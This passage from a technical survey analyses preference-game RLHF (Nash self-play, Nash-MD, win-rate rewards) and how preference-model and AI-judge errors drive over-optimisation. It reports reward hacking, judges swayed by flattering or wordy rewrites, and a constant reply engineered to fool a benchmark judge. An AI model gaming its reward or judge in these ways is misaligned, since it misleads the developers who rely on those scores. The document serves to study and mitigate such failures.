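| 2.16 | 0.002 | 0.084 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 6.80 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

At 2.16 nats the game still produces about 45 times as many glitches. At 6.80 nats most of the difference disappears, but no objective could do much better. A policy that gives only good responses is 2.30 nats from the reference, and any policy 6.80 nats away must produce glitches at least 73% of the time. Much of the harm at β = 0.05 therefore comes from how far the game lets the policy move from the reference, and a developer who monitored the KL divergence could limit that harm.

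The example also depends on whether the preference model is right to rank the rare response first. If the response were truly excellent, the same equations would apply, and the policy would produce it 78% of the time in the game at β = 0.05, compared with 0.3% under the fixed-opponent objective.

### A strict ranking without ties

The example might exaggerate the effect because it has three responses and many ties. But the equilibrium also has an exact solution when every comparison has a certain winner and each response is rare.

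Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that a given response beats, and let F(u) be the share of the equilibrium policy's responses that it beats. The density ratio is the slope of F, so the equilibrium condition is

F'(u) = exp(F(u)/β) / Z

Multiplying both sides by exp(−F/β) and integrating, with F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1, gives

F(u) = −β log(1 − ku), where k = 1 − exp(−1/β)

The largest density ratio, at u = 1, is β(exp(1/β) − 1). Against the fixed reference policy it was only about 1/β.

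| KL weight β | Largest density ratio, fixed opponent | Largest density ratio, game | KL, fixed opponent (nats) | KL, game (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2,200 | 1.30 | 2.70 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 24 million | 2.00 | 7.00 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 3.61 | 45.4 |

When the policy plays against itself, the KL divergence is about 1/(2β) − log(1/β). Halving β therefore more than doubles the divergence, whereas against a fixed opponent it adds about 0.7 nats. In self-play, the divergence is 54% of its upper limit of 1/(2β) at β = 0.1 and 91% at β = 0.01.

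If glitches are the top 0.01% of this ranking, the game produces them 12% of the time at β = 0.1 and 54% of the time at β = 0.05, compared with 0.1% and 0.2% for the fixed-opponent objective. At an equal KL divergence of 7.0 nats, the fixed-opponent figure is 26%, about half the game's. The effect therefore doesn't depend on ties, although its size varies with the preference model.

The conclusion about heavy-tailed errors also holds in self-play. With hard comparisons, a response's density ratio in the game never falls as its proxy reward rises, and as β goes to 0 the policy concentrates on ever higher-ranked responses. Under the conditions of Theorem 5, its mean true utility therefore returns to the reference policy's level, as it did with a fixed opponent, but at much larger values of β. At β = 0.01, half of the equilibrium policy's responses would rank in the top 2 × 10⁻²² fraction of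 the reference policy's responses.

No training run could find such responses by sampling from the reference policy, which suggests why the equilibrium can be so hard to reach. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a standard self-play method that compares only responses from its own successive policies. They constructed a case in which the method stays a fixed distance from the equilibrium unless the number of samples is on the order of exp(1/(4β)). At β = 0.01, the method would fail with 90% probability if it had fewer than about 1.8 billion samples. To fix this, they add a separate policy that seeks out opponents about which the data provide little information. More efficient exploration would reach the equilibrium sooner whether the responses that the preference model ranks highest are excellent or glitches.

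In *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026), self-play training on recorded comparisons requires data that cover the equilibrium policy paired with every policy a player might switch to. A fixed-opponent objective needs only comparisons with one known policy.

### Nash-MD and other choices of opponent

Nash-MD approaches the equilibrium in small steps, and its opponent lies between the current policy and the reference. With step size η, one step works as follows:

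1. Form a geometric mixture m(y) of the two policies, proportional to π(y)^(1 − ηβ) × π0(y)^(ηβ).
2. Multiply m(y) by exp(η P(y beats m)) and rescale to get the next policy.

Munos and colleagues prove that with η = 2/(β(t + 2)) at step t, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T steps is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). The exponent on the reference policy is then 2/(t + 2), so the first opponent is the reference itself, and by step 98 the exponent has fallen to 0.02. At β = 0.1, the bound guarantees a KL divergence of at most 0.01 nats only after about 80,000 steps. The bound applies to the latest policy, though, whereas many older methods converge only on average, which would mean storing a series of language models and sampling from all of them.

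For language models, Munos and colleagues use a version that keeps the exponent at a constant value w. At w = 0 the policy plays against itself, and at w = 1 it plays against the fixed reference. Any other value changes the solution. If training settles, the policy is the best reply to the mixture m, so

π(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(P(y beats m)/β)

m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − w) π0(y)^w ∝ π0(y) exp((1 − w) P(y beats m)/β)

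The second line is the equilibrium condition with a KL weight of β/(1 − w). The mixture is therefore the equilibrium of a more cautious game, and the policy is trained to beat it. For the three-response example with w = 0.5, this gives:

| Opponent during training | Glitch at β = 0.1 | Glitch at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy (w = 1) | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Equal mixture (w = 0.5) | 0.016 | 0.91 |
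| Current policy (w = 0) | 0.084 | 0.78 |

At β = 0.1 the mixture restores much of the protection, but at β = 0.05 it does worse than pure self-play. At that setting, 91% of the policy's responses are glitches, but glitches are so rare under the reference that they make up only 8% of the mixture, while good responses make up 84%. The policy therefore mostly plays against good responses, which glitches beat, and seldom against other glitches, which would only tie. These figures assume a mixture over whole responses. In practice the algorithm mixes next-token probabilities, which is not quite the same, and Munos and colleagues leave the difference to future work.

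Many self-play methods drop the reference policy. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, warn that these methods are prone to over-optimisation when the preference model is inaccurate, and they extend the game to other convex penalties. With a penalty of λ/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the best reply to any opponent has a density ratio of at most 1 + 1/λ, because a response's win probability can exceed the average by no more than 1. In the three-response example at λ = 0.05, glitches therefore cannot exceed 0.21%, and the equilibrium is more than 99% good responses. Glitches still dominate as λ goes to zero, but the bound on the density ratio grows in proportion to 1/λ, whereas under KL it grows exponentially in 1/λ.

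A developer can also end up with a self-play objective without choosing one. This happens if a GRPO run rewards each response by its win rate within its group, because the current policy wrote the whole group and is therefore its own opponent. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the mean reward of a group of K responses then amplifies the win rate by K/(K − 1), relative to rewards that depend on one response alone. With K = 2, for example, one response's gain is the other's loss, so the difference between them counts every win twice. A KL penalty included in each response's reward isn't amplified, so the effective KL weight falls from β to β(K − 1)/K. With β set to 0.1 and two responses per prompt, a run would therefore move toward the equilibrium for β = 0.05, where the three-response example has 78% glitches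 instead of 8%. With eight responses per prompt, the effective weight would be 0.0875.

Other variants change the opponents or how the results are combined. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) trains several policies together and can give each its own preference model. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average win probability with measures that can give more weight to a response's worst match-ups, since an average can hide rare but serious failures. That would not help against a glitch that the preference model ranks above everything else, because the glitch's worst result is a tie with another glitch, while a good response is certain to lose if it meets one.

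## How far can errors in a preference model mislead the winner of the game?

Glitches win the preference game because the preference model wrongly predicts that they beat everything else. Real preference models are slightly wrong about many comparisons and badly wrong about a few, but no single error can exceed 1. This limit gives a simple guarantee that depends on the errors in comparisons annotators seldom see.

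### What a small error guarantees

The learned win probability can be written as the true one plus an error:

P̂(y beats y') = P*(y beats y') + e(y, y')

Here P* is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y over y', and e lies between −1 and 1. If the model overrates y against y' by 0.2, it underrates y' against y by 0.2. Let π̂ be the equilibrium policy of the unpenalized game played on the learned probabilities, and π' any rival policy.

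1. By the definition of an equilibrium, the learned probability that π' beats π̂ is at most 1/2.
2. The true probability is the learned one minus the average error over pairs with one response from π' and one from π̂.
3. If that average error is never larger than ε in size, whichever rival we choose, then P*(π' beats π̂) ≤ 1/2 + ε.

If ε is 0.05, no rival's true win rate against π̂ can exceed 55%. When both players' objectives include a KL penalty, the limit in step 1 becomes 1/2 + β (KL(π' ‖ π0) − KL(π̂ ‖ π0)). The guarantee still holds against every rival whose KL divergence from the reference policy is no larger than π̂'s.

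A scalar reward has no comparable guarantee, because a rare response with a huge error can dominate the average score. In the game, errors do much harm only if they are common among the pairs of responses the policies actually produce. If a rival truly beats π̂ 60% of the time, the preference model's average error on those pairs must be at least 0.1. A developer could detect an error that large by asking people to judge about 400 pairs, which would estimate the true win probability with a standard error of about 0.025. But this only tests the rivals the developer thinks of, and the guarantee requires a small error against all of them.

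### How a small error grows

Developers usually measure a preference model's accuracy on pairs of responses from the reference policy. In the three-response example, suppose that people always prefer the response with the higher true utility and are indifferent when it is equal. The preference model then makes these errors:

| Comparison | Share of reference pairs | Learned win probability of the glitch | True win probability of the glitch | Error |
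|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch against good | 0.00002 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Glitch against ordinary | 0.00018 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All other comparisons are exactly right. The mean error is 0.00002 × 1 + 0.00018 × 0.5, or about 0.00011, and a test set of 1,000 pairs would have an 82% chance of containing no wrong comparison. Without a penalty, the equilibrium policy still produces only glitches, and a policy that gives only good responses beats it every time under the true preferences.

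The density ratio explains the difference. An average over pairs from π' and π̂ equals an average over reference pairs in which each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two density ratios. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

average error between π' and π̂ ≤ (root-mean-square error on reference pairs) × √(C(π') × C(π̂))

where C(π) is the average density ratio under π itself, which is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. For the reference policy, C is 1. For a policy that always gives one response, C is 1 divided by that response's reference probability, which makes it about 10 for good responses and 10,000 for glitches.

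The root-mean-square error in the example is 0.0081. The average error between two policies that each have a C of 10 can't exceed 0.081. For the glitch policy against the good policy, the formula gives 2.5, which is too large to limit the error, and the actual error is 1. Only one of the two responses comes from a new policy when the opponent is the fixed reference policy, so the limit for the glitch policy is 0.81, and the actual error is 0.55. Self-play leaves more room for error because both players can move away from the data.

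*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) uses this reasoning to prove a guarantee for a method that needs no training. The method, Best-of-Nash, draws N responses from the reference policy, scores every pair with the preference model, and samples one response from the equilibrium of the resulting table. Here ε now stands for the root-mean-square error on reference pairs, and C for its largest value over all policies. If N is at least 4C log(2/ε), no rival policy beats Best-of-Nash under the true preferences more than 1/2 + 1.5εC of the time.

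They also proved that no algorithm using the same preference model can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Suppose the reference policy gives 10,000 responses equally often. The preference model predicts that one response, R, has a 2/3 chance of beating each of the others, and it predicts ties among the others. It is wrong about only one pair, R against S. Either R always beats S, or R beats S only 1/3 of the time, and the model's output is the same in both cases. A developer who commits to either R or S may therefore be choosing the worse of the two. Whatever mixture of responses the algorithm chooses, in one of the two cases some response beats it at least 58% of the time. The model's root-mean-square error is about 0.00005 in both cases, since it is wrong about one pair in some 50 million.

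For scalar rewards, Hosseini and colleagues cite a best possible rate that grows only with the square root of C. In that rate, C is defined only for the policy the algorithm is competing with. If C is 10,000, the error is multiplied by 100 for a scalar reward and by 10,000 for general preferences, although the two errors are in different units.

A small N gives some protection in practice, because Best-of-Nash can return a glitch only if it has drawn one. With 64 draws, that happens 0.6% of the time in the three-response example. But the guarantee requires about 220,000 draws, which would almost certainly include a glitch, and its bound is far above 1 in that case. In the paper's own tests with 64 draws, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.5%. Another language model judged the summaries, so a bias it shared with the preference model would have counted as an improvement.

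### Which comparisons the data must contain

The mix of responses doesn't affect a preference model if there is enough data on every pair. But missing pairs affect a preference model more than a reward model, because a preference model has no scores to fill them in with.

Suppose people choose A over B 90% of the time and C over B 75% of the time, but nobody has compared A with C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds are 9 to 1 and 3 to 1, so A must beat C with odds of 3 to 1. Under general preferences, A might always beat C or always lose to it, and the best policy always gives whichever of the two wins. An even mixture of A and C is the safest choice, but it loses 75% of the time to the better response. More comparisons with B can't show which response is better, even though all three appear in the data.

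Self-play on recorded comparisons needs data on the equilibrium policy paired with every policy a player might switch to, because a policy is an equilibrium only if neither player gains by switching alone. In a one-player problem, data that cover the best policy are enough. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) calls this stricter two-player condition unilateral concentration, and later papers also call it unilateral coverage.

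Cui and Du proved that this condition is sufficient and that no weaker condition is. In their counterexample, each player has two actions and the data cover three of the four combinations. The fourth payoff could be 0 or 1, and the equilibrium for one value is in the opposite corner of the table from the equilibrium for the other. However much data the algorithm has on the other three combinations, its answer is off by at least 0.25 in one of the two games, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

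*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) shows that data covering an equilibrium policy well isn't enough to guarantee learning a good policy, even in preference games, where one response's win is the other's loss. Cui and Du's counterexample lacks this symmetry, so it left open whether the same difficulty could arise in language-model training. The 2024 paper constructs two preference games in which the data cover an equilibrium policy with no density ratio above 2. For any algorithm, in at least one of these games, some rival beats its policy at least 53% of the time on average, no matter how many comparisons the algorithm has seen.

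*Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) pictures unilateral coverage as a cross in a table with a row and a column for every response. If the equilibrium is a single response, the data must fill that response's row and column, but the other cells can stay empty. The paper also shows that favourable games need less than the full cross, because an algorithm can ignore rivals that would do badly even on an optimistic estimate.

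The second result in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* relaxes the condition. Its algorithm learns a preference model from recorded comparisons, then runs self-play with a penalty that includes chi-squared divergence. For any limit C on rivals' chi-squared divergence, the remaining error is at most the sum of two parts. One is the extra advantage that rivals beyond the limit would have over rivals within it. The other is proportional to C/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. In the three-response example, giving good responses is the best reply to any policy under people's true preferences, and it has a chi-squared divergence of about 9. The first part is therefore zero at C = 9, and quadrupling the data halves the second. The data don't need to cover glitches well, because the penalty keeps the policy from relying on them.

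With a KL penalty, the errors that matter are again those in the cross. *Beyond Pessimism*, by Zhang and colleagues, proves that the learned equilibrium stays near the true one if every response has a small average error against the true equilibrium policy. For a symmetric game, if that error is at most E, the total variation distance between the two equilibria is at most E/(2β). An error of 0.02 at β = 0.1 can therefore move at most 10% of the probability. At β = 0.01, the bound allows the same error to move all of it. Glitches in the three-response example have an error of about 0.97 against the true equilibrium at β = 0.1, so the bound allows any outcome. When β is small, the paper's bound on the remaining error grows like 1/β³, so keeping the bound the same after halving β takes about eight times as many comparisons.

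*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) points out that conditions that refer to the true equilibrium are circular, because a developer would have to know the equilibrium to check whether the data are good enough to find it. The paper proposes a condition that a developer can check, which requires data on the reference policy paired with every alternative. Because the equilibrium may be far from the reference, this condition adds a factor to the error bound, exp(2/β) for two players. At β = 0.1, that factor is about 485 million. The actual error for a particular model may be far smaller than the bound, but the bound can't rule out a large error when optimisation is strong.

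### One wrong score or many wrong comparisons

A single scoring error can make a reward model rank a useless response above all others, whereas a preference model would have to misjudge that response in many separate comparisons. Whether this is much less likely depends on how strongly the errors are correlated across comparisons.

Suppose the opponent gives several good responses equally often. For each one, the preference model has a 0.1 probability of wrongly preferring a particular useless response. The useless response wins more than half the time only if the model prefers it to more than half of the good responses.

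| Number of good responses | Chance of winning a majority, independent errors | Chance of winning a majority, one shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 0.0003 | 0.1 |
| 101 | about 10⁻²⁴ | 0.1 |

If errors are independent, varied responses from the opponent protect well against exploits. This protection weakens when there are many useless responses to choose from, since among a million of them about 300 would beat a majority of 11 good responses by luck. It also weakens if training makes the opponent's responses repetitive, because an exploit then has to win only one comparison.

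Errors shared across comparisons remove the defence. If the preference model favours long answers, a padded answer gains against every shorter one, whatever the shorter ones contain. A preference model that applies the sigmoid to score differences is the extreme case, because one inflated score raises the response's win probability against every opponent.

Errors can also create cycles in the model's preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 75% of the time. The preference model is right about the first two comparisons but gives C a 60% chance of beating A. Without a penalty, the equilibrium policy gives A 42% of the time, B 17% and C 42%. C, the worst response, is as common as A, and A truly beats the policy 65% of the time. If the model had also wrongly preferred C to B, the policy would give C every time and A would beat it 75% of the time. The correct comparison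 between B and C limits the damage because a player who gives C too often loses to one who gives B.

A reward model trained on the same faulty probabilities would do better here. With equal numbers of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their total wins, which are 1.15 for A, 1.00 for B and 0.85 for C, so it still puts A first. Scores can't represent a cycle, so the reward model drops the false cycle in this case, but it would also drop a real cycle in people's preferences.

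*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li et al., 2026) measures how much of a set of preferences a scalar score must fail to capture. For any three responses, it adds the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In a Bradley-Terry model, each log-odds is the difference between two scores, so the three always sum to zero. The paper's measure, the triangle-curl, is the average squared sum over random triples of responses, and it is zero only if some set of scores fits the preferences exactly.

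The sum is 2.60 for the faulty model above and 1.10 for the true preferences. The true preferences contain no cycle, but their sum isn't zero because the Bradley-Terry model would need A to beat C 90% of the time instead of 75%. Wills and colleagues show that a larger scoring network can't remove this part of the error. The measure doesn't distinguish people's real preferences from mistakes in the data, so a high value alone doesn't show that a pairwise model would be safer.

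### What misleads AI judges

Munos and colleagues suggest starting a preference model from a language model that chooses between two answers. Researchers have tested such AI judges extensively as a cheap replacement for human evaluators, and most of the biases they found are of the shared kind.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers from a standard chat benchmark and recorded which one each judge preferred. They then had a language model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judge again. The judges were two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In pairwise comparisons, the rewritten answer overtook the other about 35% of the time. When the judge scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 7, this happened 9% of the time. Larger models weren't consistently harder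 to sway, since the larger Llama model changed its preference more often than the smaller one and the larger Qwen model less often.

The benchmark has no objectively correct ranking, so some rewrites may have improved the answers. But the judges saw the same rewrites in both formats, so such improvements don't easily explain the difference between 35% and 9%. In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues used pairs that followed their formatting instructions equally well. Separate scoring gave both answers the same score in 85–93% of cases, while the pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2–7%. When two answers are equally good, a pairwise judge seems to choose based on some other difference, such as tone or length. A policy in self-play would often face such comparisons, because its opponent gives similar answers.

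Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) had already found in *The Comparative Trap* that direct comparison strengthens judges' preference for long answers and an authoritative tone. Their remedy is to have the judge reason about each answer separately before comparing the two. This improved results on a benchmark designed to mislead judges and did better than separate scoring on the standard chat benchmark. Pairwise comparison can therefore be useful if the judge first considers each answer on its own.

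Cycles are less common than these biases, at least in stronger judges. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had language models judge three other models' answers to a large set of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent for 4% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in strength, and for 8% when they were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21–23% throughout. One cause is that judges favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, but inconsistencies remained after the researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier attempts to fix the problem by rewording the judge's instructions helped only a little, and instead removes inconsistent comparisons from the data used to train judges.

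Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 language models when they averaged over all instructions. Rankings by win rate against a baseline model still changed with the choice of baseline, and rankings based on each model's results against all the others agreed better with human votes. Averaging helps because cycles on different instructions partly cancel, but it doesn't remove a preference that persists across instructions, such as one for assertive text. It also helps less when a policy responds to each prompt separately, because the game has a separate equilibrium for every prompt.

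*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most extreme failure on record, in which a program gave the same reply to every instruction. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 to compare answers with those of a GPT-4 model, a reply designed to confuse the judge reached a win rate of 86.5% after the benchmark's correction for length. The best verified result for a real language model at the time was 57.5%. The researchers prepared the reply without access to the benchmark's 805 instructions, so a single error carried over to hundreds of unrelated comparisons, as it would have to for a reply that exploits it to dominate the game.

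In the same experiments, constant replies that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of the time, so not all irrelevant text fooled the judge. But an optimised constant reply scored 9.55 out of 10 on a benchmark where the judge scores each answer alone, so scoring answers separately didn't protect against deliberate optimisation. Zheng and colleagues deliberately searched for the reply using feedback from the judge. Reinforcement learning also uses feedback from its preference model, but it would have to reach such text starting from ordinary answers.

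Newer judges write out a critique before they choose. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the critiques supported the choices by comparing each critique with one written by a person. A critique counted as flawed if it missed the person's main points. Among correct choices, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge trained for the task. On mathematics problems, by contrast, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

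A critique can differ from a person's and still be sound, so these figures may overstate the problem. The tested models are also older than the best ones available in late 2026. But the explanation that Wang and colleagues give doesn't depend on the model. A judge with only two options can often choose correctly for a poor reason, and training that rewards only the choice reinforces that reason too. High accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the unusual pairs that strong optimisation produces, where the poor reason may no longer lead to the right answer.

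## What happens in experiments when a score is replaced by a win rate?

In theory, a win rate stops a few huge scores from dominating training but preserves every error in how the scores rank responses. Experiments support both parts. Bounded rewards have prevented some dramatic failures, but policies have also learned to exploit a reward that can only be 0 or 1. When a win rate does help, the reason is harder to identify because switching to one also changes other things about training.

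### One reward model, several rewards

The most direct test keeps the reward model and changes only what training does with its scores. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, ran this test in a study they have since revised. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), takes ten answers per prompt from the reference policy and rewards a new response y with

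(1/10) × the sum of sigmoid(r(y) − r(reference answer)) over the ten answers

Under the Bradley-Terry model, this estimates the response's win probability against the reference policy, so PAR is a version of the fixed-opponent objective.

The policy was Gemma2-2B, a small open language model, trained on about 33,000 prompts with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a KL weight of 0.005. The reward model's ranking matched the recorded preference in about 70% of test pairs. After one pass through the prompts (one epoch), a larger language model, DeepSeek-V3, acted as judge and compared each policy's answers with the starting model's. The win rates below are corrected for answer length. MT-Bench is a separate test in which the judge scores conversations out of 10.

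| Reward used in training | Win rate against starting model | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Raw score, standardised | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Raw score, clipped | 0% | 1.26 |
| Log of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Raw score, min-max scaled | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Maximising the raw score made the policy far worse than the model it started from. When a user asked for presentation slides on chip design in aerospace, it replied with a meaningless stream of technical and astronomical words. This is worse than catastrophic Goodhart, which only cancels the benefit of training.

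The comparison uses the same KL weight for every reward, but the penalty is stricter for some rewards than for others. Suppose a response scores 3 points above all the reference answers, and the policy could move to one that scores 6 points above them. The raw reward rises by 3, which at a KL weight of 0.005 offsets the penalty on 600 nats of extra KL divergence. PAR's reward rises from 0.953 to 0.998, which offsets the penalty on only 9 nats. Some of PAR's advantage may therefore come from weaker optimisation. In a separate test with the raw score, Fu and colleagues raised the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1, and the win rate improved.

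The flattening of the sigmoid is a more likely explanation for PAR's result than the theoretical limits for a fixed opponent. Once the sigmoid had flattened out, further increases in the score would have added almost nothing to the reward in the time available. The limits are too loose to explain the result. At a KL weight of 0.005, they allow a KL divergence of up to 100 nats and a density ratio of up to about 10⁴³, so PAR's policy could have moved very far from the reference before reaching either one.

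### Why clipping failed

Clipping the reward to a range did no better than using the raw score, probably because the range moved during training. The clipping rule kept each reward within one standard deviation of the running mean of the scores. If the standard deviation is 1, the maximum reward is 1 when scores average 0, but 6 once training has raised the average to 5. The policy can keep raising its reward by raising the average, so the reward has no fixed limit over the whole run.

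Two other results fit this explanation. Standardising the scores, which subtracts the same running mean and divides by the standard deviation, failed just as badly. When Fu and colleagues capped the scores at a fixed value, lower caps reduced the proxy reward and improved the win rate.

Clipping prevents any single response from receiving a much higher reward than the others, so a few extreme rewards from a heavy tail could not have dominated the updates. The policy still collapsed, so in this experiment a steady drift towards overrated text was enough to ruin the model.

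Min-max scaling worked almost as well as PAR, although it keeps the scores' relative spacing. It subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range. The division is equivalent to raising the KL weight, from 0.005 to 0.1 if the scores span 20 points. The success of min-max scaling further suggests that a stricter penalty accounts for part of the improvement. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second epoch, the win rate under min-max scaling declined while PAR's stayed high, so PAR's flattening curve also seems to help.

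The curve's shape and position matter as well as its limits. Applying the sigmoid to the raw score, without subtracting a reference answer's score, worked much worse than PAR with a single reference answer. A steeper curve, sigmoid(3(x − 3)), where x is the lead over the reference answer, led to slow learning and later to reward hacking. It gives 0.0001 for a tie, 0.5 for a lead of 3 and 0.95 for a lead of 4, so nearly all the reward depends on reaching scores that ordinary answers seldom get. This curve never exceeds 1, but it isn't a win probability, which would be 0.5 for a tie.

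PAR's own reward becomes unreliable at high values. The predicted win probability matched the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, but less closely above that. A policy that raises this probability from 0.8 to 0.95 may therefore be making little real progress.

### How much depends on the critic?

Fu and colleagues attribute PAR's success mainly to its effect on the critic, a second network that PPO trains alongside the policy. The critic predicts a response's total reward from the part written so far, and the policy learns from the difference between the prediction and the result. Large rewards make these totals vary more and so harder to predict, and a poor critic makes the policy's updates erratic. In their runs, the critic's prediction error was smaller and steadier with PAR.

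They also prove that when the reward at each token is below 1 in absolute value, the variance of the total is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. At their setting of γ = 0.999 this limit is a million, which gives little practical assurance. A much lower limit follows from the fact that PAR gives its reward once, at the end of the response, because a quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25. Only the KL penalties on individual tokens add to that.

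A second set of experiments used four base models and a different dataset of conversations, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. With PPO, raw scores led to reward hacking or collapse in three of the models, and PAR prevented this. The fourth, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved steadily with either reward. Two of the researchers also judged 200 of PAR's comparisons and preferred the trained policy 70% and 71.5% of the time, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%.

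Some of these collapses were not cases of Goodhart's law. Under A2C, a simpler algorithm that also has a critic, the proxy reward of Gemma2-2B trained on raw scores first rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while its win rate fell, as expected from over-optimisation. The proxy reward then dropped to about 1.7, and the win rate fell to 0.40. A policy that exploits its reward model keeps its proxy reward high, so the second stage looks like a breakdown of training. PAR prevented both stages and kept the win rate near 0.74.

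GRPO has no critic, and there PAR made less difference:

| Base model, trained with GRPO | Raw score | PAR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | stable | stable |
| Llama3.1-8B | win rate falls from 0.68 to 0.52 | win rate ends near 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | win rate ends at 0.84 | win rate ends at 0.81 |

Fu and colleagues take the smaller effect as support for their explanation. But GRPO also divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which already limits the influence of extreme scores. So we would expect the smaller effect if the critic matters, but also if outliers matter.

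The Llama result is the clearest example in these experiments of over-optimising a win probability. PAR's proxy reward kept rising while its win rate fell, although the win rate fell less than it did with the raw score. DPO, whose objective uses unbounded log-odds, reached a win rate of about 0.74 on the same model.

Across all these experiments, PAR had little effect on the win rate of the best saved version of the policy. Its main benefit was that the policy stayed good for longer, so a developer had more time to stop training, and could tell roughly when to stop by when the reward levelled off. A developer who tested a raw-score run often enough and stopped at its peak would still have ended up with a model of about the same quality.

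### Win rates for generated images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, report an even closer comparison, in image generation. They trained the image model FLUX.1-dev with GRPO to maximise the score from the reward model UnifiedReward. The score rose throughout training, but the images became unnaturally dark. With HPSv2 as the reward model, the colours became oversaturated and quality collapsed at around step 160.

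Their main method replaces the score with a model that compares two images at a time. Each prompt produces eight images, and each image's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats. This changes both the reward model and the objective, so they added a variant that changes only the objective. This variant compares images by their UnifiedReward scores and uses the resulting hard win rates as rewards.

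| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward score | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.3 | 62.9 | 3.04 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.6 | 67.3 | 3.14 | 6.31 |
| Win rate from the same scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 3.20 | 6.35 |
| Win rate from the pairwise model | 69.5 | 70.5 | 3.26 | 6.52 |

The win-rate variant greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, although the evidence is mostly visual and the gains in the table are small. Most of the improvement in how well images match their prompts, which UniGenBench and GenEval measure, came from switching to the pairwise model.

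Training on win rates raised the UnifiedReward score from 3.04 to 3.20, while training on the score itself raised it only to 3.14. If the win rate had helped only by limiting how far a flawed proxy was optimised, the proxy score should have ended up lower than it did when trained on directly. Here the win rate seems to have made training more effective in general.

Wang and colleagues attribute the original failure to what they call illusory advantage, which is unrelated to heavy tails. UnifiedReward gives similar images almost identical scores, and GRPO then divides by their tiny standard deviation, so meaningless differences in score have as much influence as real ones. For example, if half a group scores 3.01 and the other half 3.00, the standardised rewards are +1 and −1, the same as for scores of 4 and 2.

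This explains why GRPO can amplify a small bias, but doesn't fully explain why the win rate helped. An image that scores 0.001 more than another still gets a full win, and GRPO standardises win rates too, so the rewards have the same spread in both cases. The difference is in how they are spaced. Suppose seven images score almost the same and the eighth slightly higher. With scores, the eighth image's standardised reward is about 2.65. With win rates and no ties, the top image always gets 1.53, and the others are evenly spaced below it. A win rate therefore reduces the influence of an outlier, even when the outlier's lead is tiny in absolute terms.

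When the policy's own images serve as opponents, the average reward also can't show progress, a plateau or over-optimisation. Win rates within a group always add up to the same total, as Gao and colleagues point out, so the average stays at 1/2 throughout training. A developer needs some outside measure of quality to decide when to stop.

Wang and colleagues tested robustness by reversing each comparison with probability 0.1. The UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. But random reversals are easy to tolerate because they turn an expected win rate of w into 0.1 + 0.8w, which leaves the order of the images unchanged on average. The test doesn't cover errors that would change the order, such as a consistent preference for dark images.

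### Which opponent works best?

The Nash-MD experiments tested the choice of opponent on a task of summarizing online posts. A preference model with 3 billion parameters, trained on about 93,000 human comparisons, agreed with people on 78% of test pairs, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. Each policy trained for 10,000 steps with a KL weight of 0.008, and the policies differed only in w, the weight of the reference policy in the opponent. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model, then compared their summaries.

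| Reference weight w | Win rate against reference | Win rate against self-play | Win rate against ordinary RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 50% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 50.4% | 51.9% |
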